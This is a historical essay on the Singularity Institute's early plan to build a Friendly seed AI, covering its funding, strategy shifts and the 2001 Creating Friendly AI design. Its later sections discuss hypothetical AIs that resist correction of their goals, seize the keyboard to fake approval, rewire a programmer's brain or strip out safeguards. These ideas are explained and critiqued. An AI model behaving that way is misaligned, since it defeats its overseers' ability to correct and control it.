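# The Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly seed AI first, and why it was given up

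## The institute, its people and the ideas it started from

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that wanted to build the first machine more intelligent than any human, and to build it so that it would treat people well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) incorporated it in Georgia on 27 July 2000. On its tax form for that year, the institute stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. For most of the time before then, it planned to build the machine with a small team of its own.

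### Machines that improve themselves

Most AI programs of the 1990s did only one thing. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not play draughts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason across most domains, as people do. The same program could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then organic chemistry, without its programmers rewriting it each time.

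The institute expected to build a "seed AI" rather than write a finished AGI by hand. A seed AI starts below human level but can understand and redesign itself. It might be unable to hold a conversation, for example, but still be able to read its own source code, notice that its memory lookup is slow and write a faster version. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) assumed that the seed AI would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next.

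In recursive self-improvement, each such change also makes the program better at finding the next one. An ordinary compiler (a program that turns source code into fast machine code) doesn't improve in this way. Running it on its own source produces a faster compiler, but the new compiler finds exactly the same optimisations as the old one, so the process stops after one round. A seed AI was supposed to keep improving itself. The blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quotes the idea from the institute's website: "smarter minds can produce still smarter minds".

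In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is itself intellectual work. Its successors would then leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how much ability each round adds. If the first round adds 10 units and each later round adds half as much as the one before (5, 2.5 and so on), the total gain never passes 20 and the AI levels off. If each round adds a fifth more than the last (10, 12, 14.4), the gain has no ceiling. Yudkowsky expected something like the explosive case, partly because of hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he reckoned that physics allows a mind a million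 times faster than a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. This is a fair reason to believe that intelligence could go far above human level, but it is much weaker evidence that a program starting below human level would get there on its own.

The institute took the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer. He used it for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, because our ability to predict the future breaks down there, as physics does at the centre of a black hole. In 1993 he predicted that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Other people used the word more loosely. Joshua Fox, in *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the organisations that shared the word, notes that Yudkowsky meant the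 intelligence explosion, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil meant the general acceleration of technology.

### Why the goals matter

An AI that acts needs a way to rank possible outcomes, and a utility function does this by giving each one a number. A chess program might score a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, then rate each move by multiplying these scores by their probabilities and adding up the results. A risky move that wins half the time and loses the other half is worth 0.5. A quiet move that wins 20% of the time, draws 70% and loses 10% is worth 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, so the program plays the quiet move. A utility function is one form of goal system, the part of an AI's design that determines which outcomes it pursues.

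A utility function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. This is harmless in a chess program, but if a superintelligence's utility function measured only how few human tumours exist, a world with no living humans would get a perfect score. The institute called such a system unfriendly AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals omit what humans value, whatever its makers intended. It need not hate anyone. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed "uncaring" alongside "malevolent" and "hostile" among the ways an artificial mind could turn out.

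Friendly AI, with a capital F, is an AI whose goals benefit humanity and stay that way as it rewrites itself. A Friendly medical AI would look for cures because it valued the patients, and would still value them after replacing all of its planning code. Keeping the goals intact through every rewrite, called goal stability, is the harder requirement. A programmer can inspect the goals of the first version, but the thousandth version matters more, and no human wrote it.

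### The plan in brief

The institute planned to raise money for a small team of exceptionally able researchers and programmers. The team would first work out, in theory, how to write a program that could keep modifying its own code without changing its overall goal. It would then write a seed AI with such a goal system and start it before anyone else started a self-improving AI that lacked one. The seed AI would grow far beyond human ability and carry out the task its makers had given it. Because people could not count on being able to correct it afterwards, the task had to be one that humanity as a whole would endorse.

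The institute was open about the largest of these ambitions from early on. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a 2001 news item on the site of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, includes Yudkowsky's statement that the long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI "which becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". A decade later, the institute still aimed to go first. In a February 2011 interview, staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that their mission was ultimately to get Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI (Karnofsky 2011). Other parts of the plan were added or changed later. The January 2000 version relied on an open-source AI industry, and Yudkowsky did not publish his account of what the AI should do until 2004.

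The plan depended mainly on two premises. The first was that the intelligence explosion would be fast enough for the first seed AI to leave every rival behind. If improvement were slow, several AIs would grow up side by side, and starting first would matter much less. The second was that high intelligence does not bring good goals with it. If it did, nobody would need a theory of stable goals, and the right course would be to build a seed AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky did not hold this premise from the start. According to Timelines, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, so he helped to found the institute before his view had settled.

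### AI around 2000

Around 2000, a plan for a handful of people to overtake the whole field of artificial intelligence did not look absurd from the inside, as it would have if the field had been large, well funded and advancing. The field was still in the "AI winter", a loss of funding and reputation that followed the failed promises of the 1980s. Fox, who worked for the software company Unicorn, recalls that staff there would not use the phrase "artificial intelligence" even among themselves, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science. Successful programs, such as Deep Blue, handled only narrow problems, and no laboratory had an obvious lead in building general intelligence.

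There was also no accepted theory of what general intelligence is. In 2002 the institute released a draft of Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. In his announcement, published in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he wrote that everyone had been waiting for science to "cough up" such a theory and that this was the institute's attempt. If the missing ingredient was an idea, a small group that had it would outdo a far larger group without it. A seed AI made a small group's chances look better still, because the program itself would do most of the development work once it was running.

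One weakness in this reasoning is that a field without a theory also lacks a good way to tell a right theory from a wrong one. In the same period, the Foresight Institute passed on a report that a Russian scientist, Vitaly Valtsev, claimed to have built an artificial brain with human intellectual potential. Its editors filed the item under "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". An outsider in 2001 could not judge the Singularity Institute's ideas any better than Valtsev's.

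### Founders and leaders

Yudkowsky was twenty when the institute began. He had published the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* at seventeen and a design sketch, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998. His readers were on the extropian and transhumanist mailing lists, where people discussed life extension, nanotechnology and the use of technology to exceed human limits. He posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three of these lists on 1 January 2000. That February the first message went out on SL4, the list where much of the institute's early argument took place. (The letters stand for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how alarming an idea about the future is.) When the institute became able to receive tax-deductible gifts in April 2001, he told the Extropians list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001). The Atkinses provided the early money.

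For its first years the institute had no executive director. Yudkowsky wrote to SL4 in April 2003 that it needed one, along with "extremely bright programmers". In March 2004 the institute announced Tyler Emerson as executive director. His background was in nonprofit management and fundraising. Under Emerson the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and started the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference first held at Stanford in May 2006.

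Emerson also brought in Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. According to Timelines, Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in a fundraiser that ended in February 2006, and he joined the board of advisors that same month. He, and later his foundation, kept giving until 2015. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among donors of at least $500,000.

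Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar became president. Vassar left in 2012 to found a medical advice company. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He ran the institute until 2015, so he was in charge for most of the period when it gave up the plan.

### Money and staff

In its May 2004 newsletter, the Singularity Institute (2004) asked major donors to pledge a combined $10,000 to match the same amount in smaller gifts. The whole sum was to go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The first donor had promised $2,000. Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed the institute's tax filings from 2002 to 2009 before deciding whether to donate, and found an end-of-year balance of about $32,450 for 2004. The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and began reporting salaries for its officers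 in 2006.

The growth that began in 2006 came from a few people. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart had expected a broad base of small donations from futurism enthusiasts and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch". The institute's controls grew more slowly than its income. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, discovered a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. The institute made her its chief compliance officer the next month.

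For the last years of the plan, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax filings, gives these totals:

| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |

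Even these figures overstate what was available for AI research. The Summit accounts for part of both the income and the costs until December 2012, when Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had bought the conference. Expenses fell by almost half the following year.

In his interview notes of February 2011, Karnofsky recorded four full-time employees: Yudkowsky at about $80,000 a year, Vassar at $60,000, Willey (by then chief operating officer) at $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon at $36,000. Three more people received room, board and $1,500 a month, and a changing group of visiting fellows received only room and board. The staff estimated total costs at around $500,000 a year and income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000. These were rough figures from a conversation, and the 2010 filing showed higher costs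 and income, but Thiel's share was large by either set of figures.

None of these people was writing a seed AI. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academic journals, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Some of the fellows were working on decision theory and on models of friendliness, which was the closest anyone came to the first technical step of the plan. The staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork, and that the project itself could cost several million dollars a year once they had the theory and the team.

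## The Plan to Singularity, 2000: from an open-source industry to a private team

Yudkowsky wrote his first plan before the Singularity Institute existed. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), announced on January 1, 2000, proposed starting an AI industry with open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, use and change). The document is 403 kilobytes long and covers programming languages, nonprofit law, software patents and how to write for magazines. Yudkowsky gave up its strategy in less than a year. He still aimed to build a seed AI, but by early 2001 he expected a private team to do it.

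### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wrote the plan mainly to get ahead of a war fought with nanotechnology, which he then saw as a greater threat than unfriendly AI. By nanotechnology he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop military uses and then turn immediately to blackmail or attack. He argued that nanoweapons would lack the built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely, and that most people on Earth could die, possibly everyone. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the steps leading to such a war, so the plan's timetable rested on a fairly loose premise.

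He set the deadline by guessing when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and no other breakthrough came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010 or a little earlier, though no laboratory had built a self-copying molecular machine by then. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040. To come before nanotechnology, AI had to arrive at least ten years ahead of schedule, which he thought possible because money and programmers could speed it up. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up. He set the target for a seed AI at 2010, with 2005 "being preferable", and called the dates his best guesses.

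He also gave a rule for choosing between actions, which is to weigh their outcomes by probability, as the chess program does with its moves. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the singularity, while for another the chances are 20% and 45%. He did not put values on the outcomes, but if the singularity counts as 1, nanowar as −1 and everything else as 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25. The second is therefore better, even though it makes the singularity less likely. Yudkowsky said he never did this arithmetic in practice and only tried to get the relative sizes roughly right.

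He therefore concluded that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". For example, he thought people who preferred uploading to AI should not sabotage AI projects, because the fight would make both less likely and nanowar more likely. By contrast, the institute later held that the kind of singularity mattered more than anything else.

If nanotechnology arrived first anyway, he wanted designs for survival stations in space to be ready. He also proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, without running it. Nanotechnology would bring much faster computers, which could make up for the AI's lack of intelligence.

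### An industry built on cheaper software

In January 2000 Yudkowsky believed that no single project could raise enough money to build something as complicated as a mind. He therefore wanted to copy the growth of the Web, where small groups had written the basic protocols and the rest of the world had supplied the content. Aicore, a free architecture for AI programs, would be the equivalent of the protocols. Outside programmers would write "domdules", or domain modules, to let the AI work in particular fields.

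A domdule had to do what he called representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. For cash-flow analysis, one of the fields he suggested, the module would need data structures for accounts and payments (representing) and small routines to detect problems such as a bill falling due before a customer pays (noticing). It would have to connect the problem to the goal of staying solvent (understanding) and come up with a payment schedule that avoids it (inventing). Aicore would provide the general reasoning, so that a skill the AI had learned in one field, such as looking for anomalies, would carry over to the next.

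The first customers were to be programmers. People have a visual cortex for seeing but no "codic cortex" for reading code, so Yudkowsky compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI that could perceive code would find bugs and make large projects cheaper. He put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have a strong reason to use Aicore and improve it. The same work would bring the seed AI closer, because a program that understands source code in general can eventually understand its own. The industry would therefore pay for the research without having to believe in the singularity.

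Flare, the second project, was a new programming language. It would store programs, data and the state of a running program in XML, a text format that allows labelled notes to be attached to anything. One program might mark a number as a price in dollars, and another could, without disturbing the first program, add a note that the price looked too high. Aicore would read and write such notes. The two projects would eventually produce a compiler that could translate any language into Flare and Flare into fast machine code, which would let it optimise the AI's own source code. Yudkowsky had over half a megabyte of design notes for Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware".

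His schedule allowed six months to a year for a first public version of Flare and two to three years for an Aicore that did something impressive. Winning a substantial number of users would take at least four years, leaving six for everything else. In the last stage, the institute would turn the best available Aicore into a true seed AI. If its own computers were too weak, it would spend a couple of million dollars to quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days. He also wanted a small nanotechnology lab in the basement, which the AI would use to build molecular machines. These would spread unseen and then disable the world's nuclear weapons.

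Yudkowsky (1999) had already written a timetable for this ending in *The next 100 months*. In it, the seed AI starts running on the world's spare computing time on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it begins to rewrite itself wholesale, at 10 it takes over the basement lab, and by 2 p.m. the singularity has happened, with "no time to panic". By the time he published the plan, he had dropped the idea of running the AI across the Internet, mainly because it would attract regulation and public protest.

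### Staff, money and the public

The costs were guesses, as Yudkowsky said himself, because he could find little information on what nonprofits spend. He thought in orders of magnitude:

| Funding | What the institute could do with it |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Register as a nonprofit and look for donors |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | Employ two developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
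| About $10 million | Employ full development teams, writers and a recruiter of volunteers and corporate users |
| About $100 million to $1 billion or more | Build the seed AI, perhaps before nanowar |

He wanted about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available so that the project could last three years. In 2011, after more than a decade of fundraising, the institute's revenue was still only enough for the two-developer stage on this scale.

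He expected the money to come from foundations at first and later from Silicon Valley millionaires. He ruled out venture capital because he thought an investor would insist on owning the architecture, which would leave the project with "ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers". He thought a small closed team like that would be too slow.

He also saw open source as protection against the institute's own board. He feared that rich donors on the board would lose their nerve once a seed AI was ready to run, or demand crude rules for it. When he asked who should decide how to program the last AI, he answered "Well, me, of course", then said more generally that it should be whoever understood the AI best. If the board interfered, the engineers could take the public code and start another institute. He wanted to publish the accounts and even staff salaries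 to make it easier for them to do so.

Yudkowsky advised aiming publicity first at programmers and science fiction readers, with perhaps one useful recruit for every thousand people who read an article. Silicon Valley would come next, and the general public last, only if it could not be avoided. He wanted introductory articles to leave out the most alarming parts, but writers must never state anything they did not believe, and a reader who later learned the whole story should not feel deceived. This is a decent rule for writing articles, but it is less convincing as a way to treat people whose lives the project would change completely, and whose ignorance of it he counted among the conditions for the safest path.

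He saw regulation purely as an obstacle. He wanted supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI development, and to evade the rules if they lost. He also wanted the institute to keep copies of its work offshore and be able to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. In the worst case, the programmers could go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously. He thought a complete ban in the United States unlikely, so he treated all this as contingency planning.

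### Why open source went

By April 2001 Yudkowsky had put a notice at the top of the plan calling much of it obsolete since the institute's creation in July 2000. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not then plan to use open-source development. He had compressed the timeline into three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

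The better understanding came from a new version of Yudkowsky's design sketch, which he released on 18 May 2000 in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He wrote that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", but added that the published part was only the beginning.

Yudkowsky explained the change most plainly on a mailing list the following January. A reader, Jim Fehlinger, had noticed that Yudkowsky's date for the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked what had changed. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he used to imagine the whole human race pooling its computers to build a seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network" (a cluster of ordinary computers).

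Part of the difference was a lower estimate of the hardware needed. He reasoned that because neurons fire so slowly, the brain uses huge numbers of them in parallel to do work that a fast processor could do one step after another. A spreadsheet would also need massively parallel hardware if each part ran at 200 steps a second. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude, from 10^17 operations a second to between 10^13 and 10^14.

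The argument is a good reason to lower the estimate, but nobody could work out by how much, because the share of the brain's parallel work that could run in sequence was unknown. Even the lower figure was large for a small group. A hundred one-gigahertz computers, at about a billion operations a second each, would have fallen short of it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Yudkowsky could answer that a seed AI starts below human level and makes its own code more efficient, but then the plan's success depended entirely on the AI's design.

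Another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked the next day where she could find that design, along with the project plan, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky (2001) answered that he had said he thought he knew how to build the AI, not that he had written the design down. He said the institute first had to get tax-exempt status. Then he had to make the design detailed enough for very able engineers to start work, and he had to raise the money and hire them. So he had changed the strategy based on an idea that nobody else could yet check.

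### A mind in five levels

He developed the idea further in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which appeared in May 2001, and in the draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which followed in April 2002. The second text divides a mind into five levels, each building on the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation (Yudkowsky, 2002). The code runs the sensory modalities, which let the AI perceive some kind of object. The AI forms concepts, such as "three", from what it perceives, combines them into thoughts, and strings thoughts together in deliberation to solve a problem.

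Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, had argued that an AI needs a sensory environment to anchor its thoughts, but that computer code already provides one, so the AI does not need human senses. A program that could see code as directly as people see a table would have a natural advantage in redesigning itself.

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a post from August 2001, gives the clearest account of how a team would build all this. The first steps were to get the parts working separately and then to make them produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the machinery until it generated that thought, but they could not write code just for that case.

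Next, the team would write concepts by hand, first "three billiard balls" and later "number". They would then delete "three billiard balls", put the AI in a simulated world where that concept was obvious and useful, and see whether the AI formed it by itself. The hardest test would be whether it could form "number" unaided. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI partway along these tracks could learn tic-tac-toe. He said he had left out memory, the senses and "whole bunches of stuff".

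The wider project had the three stages he had mentioned in his notice. In the first, the programmers build general intelligence while simple, unintelligent self-modification runs in the background. In the second, the AI uses its intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and eventually rewrites its Flare code as machine code of its own. After that, the work is more like teaching than programming. In the third, the AI's skills, especially in design, reach human level, perhaps with extra hardware. Yudkowsky thought this stage would probably be the shortest. He wanted the safeguards on the AI's goals, the subject of *Creating Friendly AI*, in place by the time the AI moved to machine code.

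The background process in the first stage was modeled on Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to its own heuristics. Such a program might change the rule "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko found new designs for computer chips and helped Lenat win a national tournament of a space-war game in 1981. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only real attempt at an artificial mind. He found the lack of other attempts "oddly comforting", because it meant the field had no long record of failure at the task.

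### Was a small team enough?

The levels and stages made a small team look sufficient because people would write only the first part of the mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a finished superintelligence takes 10,000 programmer-years of work. If the AI takes over the work after 1%, people must supply 100 programmer-years, which is ten programmers for a decade. If it takes over only after 30%, they must supply 3,000, which is three hundred programmers for a decade. The January 2000 plan assumed something like the second case. By 2001 Yudkowsky had moved to the first, though he had built nothing that could show when the AI would take over.

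Eurisko shows that a program can usefully change its own rules, but it doesn't settle this question, because it never went on to general intelligence and Lenat guided it closely. He credited himself with about 60% of the tournament win. Yudkowsky would reply that Eurisko lacked the upper levels of his design and so could not understand what it was changing. He may have been right about what was missing, but that leaves open whether a few people could supply it.

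Even if the AI takes over, each improvement must also make the next one easy enough to find. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson objected that tools often help to improve one another, but that such loops usually run out quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky eventually named the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He added that people had made very little attempt to treat Good's intelligence explosion formally. So in 2000 he had no calculation that could justify cutting the project from an industry to a team.

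Even if a small team could build a seed AI, the institute's team would not necessarily build one first. Lower costs would help everyone, including companies with more programmers and better computers. The institute would have an advantage only if it had the right theory and others did not.

The change of plan also removed the best way to test the theory. Under the open-source plan, thousands of programmers would have tried Aicore on real problems, and they would have stopped using it if it failed to find bugs or make software cheaper. Yudkowsky would have learned this within about four years. A private team could report progress on its own milestones, but outsiders would not be testing its work in this way. The engineers also lost the public code that was meant to protect them from the board, and Yudkowsky offered no replacement in his notice.

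### Flare and the missed dates

The programming language, Flare, stayed open source after Yudkowsky had given up on open source for the AI. The institute launched Flare as a public project on 23 July 2001, with features inspired by Python, Java, Lisp and several other languages. Timelines describes it as an aid to creating a superhuman AI. Two weeks after the launch, Yudkowsky told SL4 that Flare was only a more powerful tool and would not determine the AI's design. Flare was supposed to be the easy part, a conventional job that would give the institute an early success and that Yudkowsky could delegate. The institute cancelled it in 2003, and in 2011 had still not started building the AI.

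In January 2000, Yudkowsky treated 2010 as the deadline by which a seed AI had to exist, not as the most likely date for one. A year later, he made a forecast. In his January 2001 reply to Fehlinger, he defended 2008 as his expectation, with a range that still went up to 2020, and called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" it. The entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, gives a similar forecast of a seed AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The archive took this forecast from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and credits it to *Creating Friendly AI*, so the mailing-list reply is firmer evidence of what he believed at the time.

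Yudkowsky later called all his writing dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" on his website. That includes *The Plan to Singularity*, both versions of *Coding a Transhuman AI* and the 2002 draft on the levels of intelligence.

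## Creating Friendly AI, 2001: the first design for a benevolent goal system

Yudkowsky's dismissal of his early work also covers *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute released on 15 June 2001. While his other technical writing of the time was mostly about how to make a program intelligent, this nearly book-length document was about how to give it the right goals and make sure it kept them. A few years earlier, he had thought nobody needed to work on that problem.

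### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would work out what is right and then do it. He also had an argument for building one quickly, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), a blog post about his own mistakes. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility gives no reason to choose one action over another, and we should act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to agree on what it is, so we need something smarter to find it. On this view, the objection that a superintelligence might kill everyone implied either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right, in which case building it wasn't wrong.

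The weak point of *Creating Friendly AI* is its unstated assumption that a mind that discovers what is right must act on it. A chess program with all of moral philosophy in its memory would still choose its moves by their chance of winning. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that grasps it.

Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with a question about fairness. He thought he had shown that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody had a good reason to fight over it. Then, he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless", and would therefore have a reason to support a rival project that respected this wish. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret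 it. So he began to design a fallback morality for the AI to use if it found none of its own. This made him think for the first time about how to write a morality into a program, and he credits his progress to that work, whatever his reasons for starting it.

Friendly AI was still only a contingency plan for Yudkowsky in 2001, according to his post *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008). He still wanted to go as fast as possible, share information freely and start coding once the institute had the money. The 2001 text seems more worried. In it, he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that designers should assume they could not risk a single irreversible error. He admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the years, and a reader replied that the change had mostly happened about a year earlier than he said,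 so the posts are less reliable about when he changed his mind than about why.

### Designing for the worst case

Yudkowsky compared designing Friendly AI to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Like the engineer, Yudkowsky wanted a design that would work under extreme conditions, such as an AI that became superintelligent within weeks or hours, had its own nanotechnology and could change any part of its goal system. It also had to work if the programmers had made basic philosophical mistakes. Goals that held up under these conditions would probably hold up in an AI that ran a city's traffic lights, but success with traffic lights would be little evidence that they would hold up in a superintelligence.

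These assumptions ruled out keeping the AI ignorant or restraining it by force. An AI that rewrites itself can remove any safeguard it has no reason to keep, so Yudkowsky wanted features the AI would restore if somebody deleted them. He did not want programmers to think in terms of "controlling" the AI.

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems: getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly (content), enabling it to learn what is Friendly (acquisition), and making it want to learn (structure). He put most of his effort into structure, because he was nearly certain that programmers would get some of the content wrong, and an AI that wanted to learn could repair their mistakes. For content he used a working model called "volition-based Friendliness", in which the AI should not cause pain, death or changes that people had not chosen, should try to prevent them, and should try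 to fulfil people's requests.

### One goal at the top

In the 2001 design, Friendliness is the only thing the AI values for its own sake. Yudkowsky called such a goal a supergoal. Every other goal is a subgoal, which has value only as far as the AI expects it to lead to the supergoal.

In one of his examples, an action is worth 14.81 and another event has an 83% chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the AI learns something that lowers the value of the action to 10.06, the value of the event automatically falls to 8.35, and nobody has to correct the subgoals one by one.

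The same rule applies to self-improvement. The programmers want the AI to spend most of its early life improving itself, and Yudkowsky wanted it to do so for the same reason they do, which is that a more capable Friendly AI can do more good later. He considered it a serious mistake to take the obvious shortcut of making self-improvement a second supergoal, stronger than Friendliness, because such an AI would go on improving itself even if people suffered for it. In his design, Friendliness never has to overrule self-improvement, because self-improvement that doesn't lead to Friendliness has no value.

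A young AI won't see all of these connections, so the programmers can point them out. In another example, the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It also believes that the programmers would probably say so if it were true and would almost never say so if it were false, so its confidence rises to 99.9% when they do.

All this works only if the supergoal itself is right. If the programmers make a mistake there, it spreads to every subgoal.

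### A goal the AI could be wrong about

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to stop anyone from correcting them. Suppose it has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete the third. If the AI agrees, its future self will pursue only the first two, so refusing serves its current goals better.

Yudkowsky proposed treating the supergoal as the AI's best current estimate of Friendliness, rather than as its definition. He called this "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI, which the AI may have misunderstood. The AI would then treat what the programmers say as evidence about Friendliness, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather.

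Suppose the AI is 90% sure that its goal content is right. It believes that the programmers would make a certain correction with probability 0.05 if the content were right and 0.8 if it were wrong. They make the correction. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the content is right is now:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36

Out of 1,000 such cases, the AI's goals would be right in 900, and the programmers would still correct them in 45 of those. The goals would be wrong in the other 100, and the programmers would correct them in 80. So the goals would be right in only 45 of the 125 cases with a correction, or 36%. If the programmers made no correction, the AI's confidence in its goals would rise to about 98%. An AI that started at 100% would stay there whatever the programmers did, so the design depends on the AI starting with some doubt.

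Yudkowsky warned that an AI's doubt about its goals was not enough. Suppose the AI's "probability" that it has been Friendly is only a number that goes up when someone types "You have been Friendly". The AI's real goal is then to get that message typed, which it could do by taking over the keyboard. To avoid this, the AI has to believe that the programmers know something about Friendliness and that this knowledge causes what they type. It would then not treat a message it typed itself as evidence that it had been Friendly.

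This is a good answer to the keyboard problem, but it doesn't explain why the AI should believe that the programmers know anything about Friendliness. Yudkowsky expected that, at least at first, the AI would believe this because the programmers had typed it in too.

### Tracing mistakes to their causes

The next part of the design, which Yudkowsky called "causal validity semantics", lets the AI look for mistakes that nobody has pointed out. The AI builds a model of how it came to exist, including what its programmers wanted and how they turned this into code. Suppose a programmer means to write "never deceive users" but types "never disobey users". The AI could trace the rule to a typing error and conclude that the programmer never intended it.

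Yudkowsky illustrated the need for these parts with four short dialogues, in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. The first AI refuses to change its goal because changing it would mean fewer copies. The second has a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goal system, so it plans to rewire his brain. The third understands that its goals should come from what a sane programmer wants, so it accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth has been wrong about its goals before and knows that a ten-second delay does very little harm compared with destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks the programmer before acting.

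If the whole design worked, Yudkowsky hoped that different teams would end up with the same AI, because a Friendly AI would correct whatever errors its builders had put in. The teams' only real choice would be whether to make it Friendly. He added that the AI would need some correct content to start from and that the resulting AIs might not match perfectly. In 1997 he had expected every superintelligence to find the right morality. He now expected this only of a well-built one, and he had no working system to test the idea on.

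### Safeguards during the ascent

Other safeguards applied while the AI was growing. In a "controlled ascent", the AI's growth would pause or slow after a sudden jump in ability so that the programmers could catch up. The AI would also have injunctions, which are rules to follow even when they look pointless at the time. Yudkowsky compared them to always leaving for the airport 30 minutes early. This usually wastes half an hour, but missing a flight is much worse, and travellers can't foresee every delay.

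He also considered a "flight recorder" that would let people reconstruct every moment of the AI's history. Checking the full record would take as much computing power as the AI had ever used, and people would have to write the inspection tools without the AI's help. He thought only a very rich project could afford it.

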